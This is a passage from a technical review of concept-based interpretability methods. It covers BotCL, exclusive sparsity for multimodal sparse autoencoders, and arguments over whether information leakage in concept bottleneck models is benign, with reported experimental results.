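If the concepts are independent, both assumptions favour the correct code when the concepts are rare, but neither distinguishes the codes when they are common. If the concepts are correlated, both assumptions favour the scrambled code, because "exactly one is present" is then a rare event independent of $b$, and so looks more like a proper concept than $a$ does. Removing only correlations, as concept whitening does, would favour the same wrong code.

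Labels work much better in this case, because birds with only one of the two traits reveal which unit is wrong. But labels constrain only a unit's values, and the encoder may compute those values from the wrong part of the image. If the two traits always occurred together in training, a "red wing" unit could respond to beaks without any penalty.

#### Consistent and distinct image regions

Images provide another source of information, because many concepts have a location in the image and a typical appearance. *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses both in BotCL, a classifier that learns its own concepts from class labels alone. For each concept, the network learns a search pattern and marks the regions of the image that match it. It then converts the total match into a value between 0 and 1, and a linear layer predicts the class from these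 values.

The *consistency* term in the loss rewards similarity between the regions a concept marks across the images where it is active. The *distinctness* term penalises different concepts whose regions look alike on average. Other terms push the values towards 0 or 1 and encourage images of the same class to have similar concepts.

An xor feature would score poorly on consistency, because it would have to mark wings in some images and beaks in others. But the comparison uses the network's own representation of each region, so it works only if that representation separates wings from beaks.

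Wang and colleagues tested BotCL on generated images in which combinations of five shapes define 15 classes. With 15 concepts, BotCL classified 99.8% correctly, but its purity, a measure of whether each concept covers only one shape, was 0.74. Clustering the image features gave a purity of 0.98 but an accuracy of only 74.7%. With five concepts, one per shape, BotCL's purity fell to 0.45. Having more concepts than shapes evidently improved purity, but many concepts still covered several shapes.

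On real photographs, changing the weights of the consistency and distinctness terms hardly affected accuracy. This is consistent with the count of codes, since many sets of concepts support the task equally well. Pushing the values harder towards 0 or 1 reduced accuracy because, according to Wang and colleagues, the values also encode things like the area a concept occupies. In a user study on the bird photographs, participants identified something consistent in a BotCL concept in 87% of responses, compared with 95% for regions marked by hand and 21% for random scribbles.

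#### Exclusive sparsity

An ordinary sparse autoencoder for a model that handles images and text treats each image patch separately. As a result, a feature for park benches may also respond to the grass around them. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, first group the patches of each image into regions, using their closeness in the image and how much the model's attention connects them. If $s_j^g$ is the strength of feature $j$ in region $g$, they add the penalty

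$$L_{\text{es}} = \frac1N \sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_{g} s_j^g\Big)^2.$$

This penalty is called *exclusive sparsity*. One feature that is active with strength 1 on both a bench and the grass adds $(1+1)^2 = 4$ to the sum, while two features that are each active on one region add a total of $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$, so training favours a separate feature for each region. A second penalty, *group sparsity*, encourages the use of few features per region.

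The same arithmetic applies to two benches in one image, so the penalty can also split a single concept across several features. Liao and colleagues report that their autoencoder can distinguish individual people where the ordinary one has a general "person" feature. They count this as finer detail, but it could equally result from this splitting. Because the penalty compares only regions within one image, it doesn't penalise a feature for responding to benches in one photograph and grass in another.

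The penalty also can't distinguish between different ranges of values in which a feature is on. Liao and colleagues compute it from whether the feature is on or off, so the levels 1/3, 2/3 and 1 of $z$ all count as on.

In an ablation on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model for images and text, exclusive sparsity raised the overlap between each feature's active patches and a region from 0.524 to 0.568, or to 0.555 with group sparsity added. Training used these same regions, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. A more independent test used a separate image-and-text model to measure how similar the inputs that activate each feature are to one another. For features that respond to both images and text, similarity rose in all four layers tested. For features that respond only to images, it fell in three of the four, and these features became much more common, rising from 27% to 58% in layer 15. When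 the two groups are weighted by how common they are, the average similarity for images rose in layer 5 and fell slightly in the other three layers.

### The case for allowing leakage

All of these methods treat extra information in a concept's feature as a defect. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* argues that a strict ban on it is ill-posed. Labelled concepts rarely contain everything a task needs, because labels are expensive and nobody can list every relevant concept in advance. When they leave something out, even a well-trained model can't be accurate unless the missing information also reaches its final layers.

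The paper calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. Suppose that each concept's representation splits into a part $\bar C_i$, which a correction changes, and a remainder $R_i$, which it leaves alone. *Sufficiency* means that the remainders contain everything about the answer that the labelled concepts lack:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C).$$

*Localisation* means that what each concept contributes to the answer sits in the part that a correction changes. To encourage both, the paper adds an extra task loss, computed after replacing every concept with its true value. If corrections change only the $\bar C_i$ and the final part is flexible enough, the lowest value that this loss can reach is

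$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C).$$

The first term on the right is fixed by the data, so minimising the loss maximises the useful information in the remainders. This proof assumes localisation. The paper's explanation is that using a corrected value where it already is would be simpler for a network than storing the concept again elsewhere, which is plausible but unproven.

#### Evidence from an incomplete set of bird concepts

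The main experiment uses the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. It compares an independently trained model with a *hybrid* model, which has 500 extra unlabeled units and uses the new loss.

| | Independent | Hybrid with the new loss |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Average AUC for the concepts | 93.9% | 93.7% |

The hybrid model also did better across the whole series of corrections. For each species, the paper listed the five bottleneck units with the largest weights. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, about the same as two independent models with different random seeds (4.5). Without the new loss, the overlap was only 2.0.

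The paper acknowledges that leakage can be harmful. Without the new loss, corrections had little effect on several leaky models in the incomplete bird task. The paper also says leakage may cause trouble on inputs unlike the training data, but it describes reliance on misleading patterns as a general problem of neural networks.

This is good evidence that a leaky model can be accurate and still respond to corrections. The comparison of weights is less convincing, because 500 small weights can add up to a large effect. The extra units, whose meanings are unknown, presumably account for most of the 26-point gain in accuracy.

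#### Whether leakage makes a model less interpretable

The paper's other main claim is that objections based on interpretability are unfalsifiable because critics rarely define the term. But *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with the paper, gives a testable definition. Under this definition, a model is interpretable to a person if running the model and translating its output into human terms gives the same result as translating its inputs into human terms and letting the person work out the answer.

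By this standard, leakage does make the final layer less interpretable. Suppose the layer receives $z$ under the name "red wing" and outputs $b$. The values 0 and 1/3 both translate to "no red wing", but the model gives different answers for them. No rule based on "red wing" can match both, so the person agrees with the model only half the time. Barbiero and colleagues treat interpretability as a matter of degree, so the hybrid bird model would still count as partly interpretable.

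*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* replies that no model can fully explain its predictions when the concepts are incomplete, with or without leakage. This seems to confuse the model's prediction with the correct answer. Incomplete concepts limit a model's accuracy, but if the model uses only its concept values, those values completely determine its prediction, even when it is wrong. The paper argues more convincingly that many users would prefer an accurate model with partial explanations to a much less accurate one with complete explanations.

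#### Leakage between concepts

The argument from incomplete concepts supports only task leakage, not encoding one labelled concept in another's feature. If $b$ has its own unit, a second copy in the unit for $a$ adds no information that the task is missing. Moreau and colleagues hold that both kinds of leakage make explanations less faithful. A critic could accept the case for task leakage and still argue that leakage between concepts is always harmful.

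For single numbers, that reply is mostly right. Suppose one unit holds $z$, another holds $b$, and a person corrects the red-wing value for a bird without a curved beak by setting $z$ to 1. The two units now hold contradictory values for the beak, and the prediction depends on which one the later layers use. But "always" is too strong. A second copy of $b$ could compensate for errors in $b$'s own unit, and a copy that no later layer uses doesn't harm predictions. Two units can also share information just because both give uncertain values for the same blurred photographs. The experiments don't show how much harm this kind of leakage does by itself. In the ablation by Moreau and colleagues, for example, both kinds of leakage fell together.

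The defence doesn't justify shared features even for task leakage, because overwriting a feature's single number also erases the extra information it carries. The hybrid model keeps that information in separate units. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes much the same design as future work, with each named unit carrying only its own concept and an additional unlabelled part of the bottleneck carrying whatever else the task needs.
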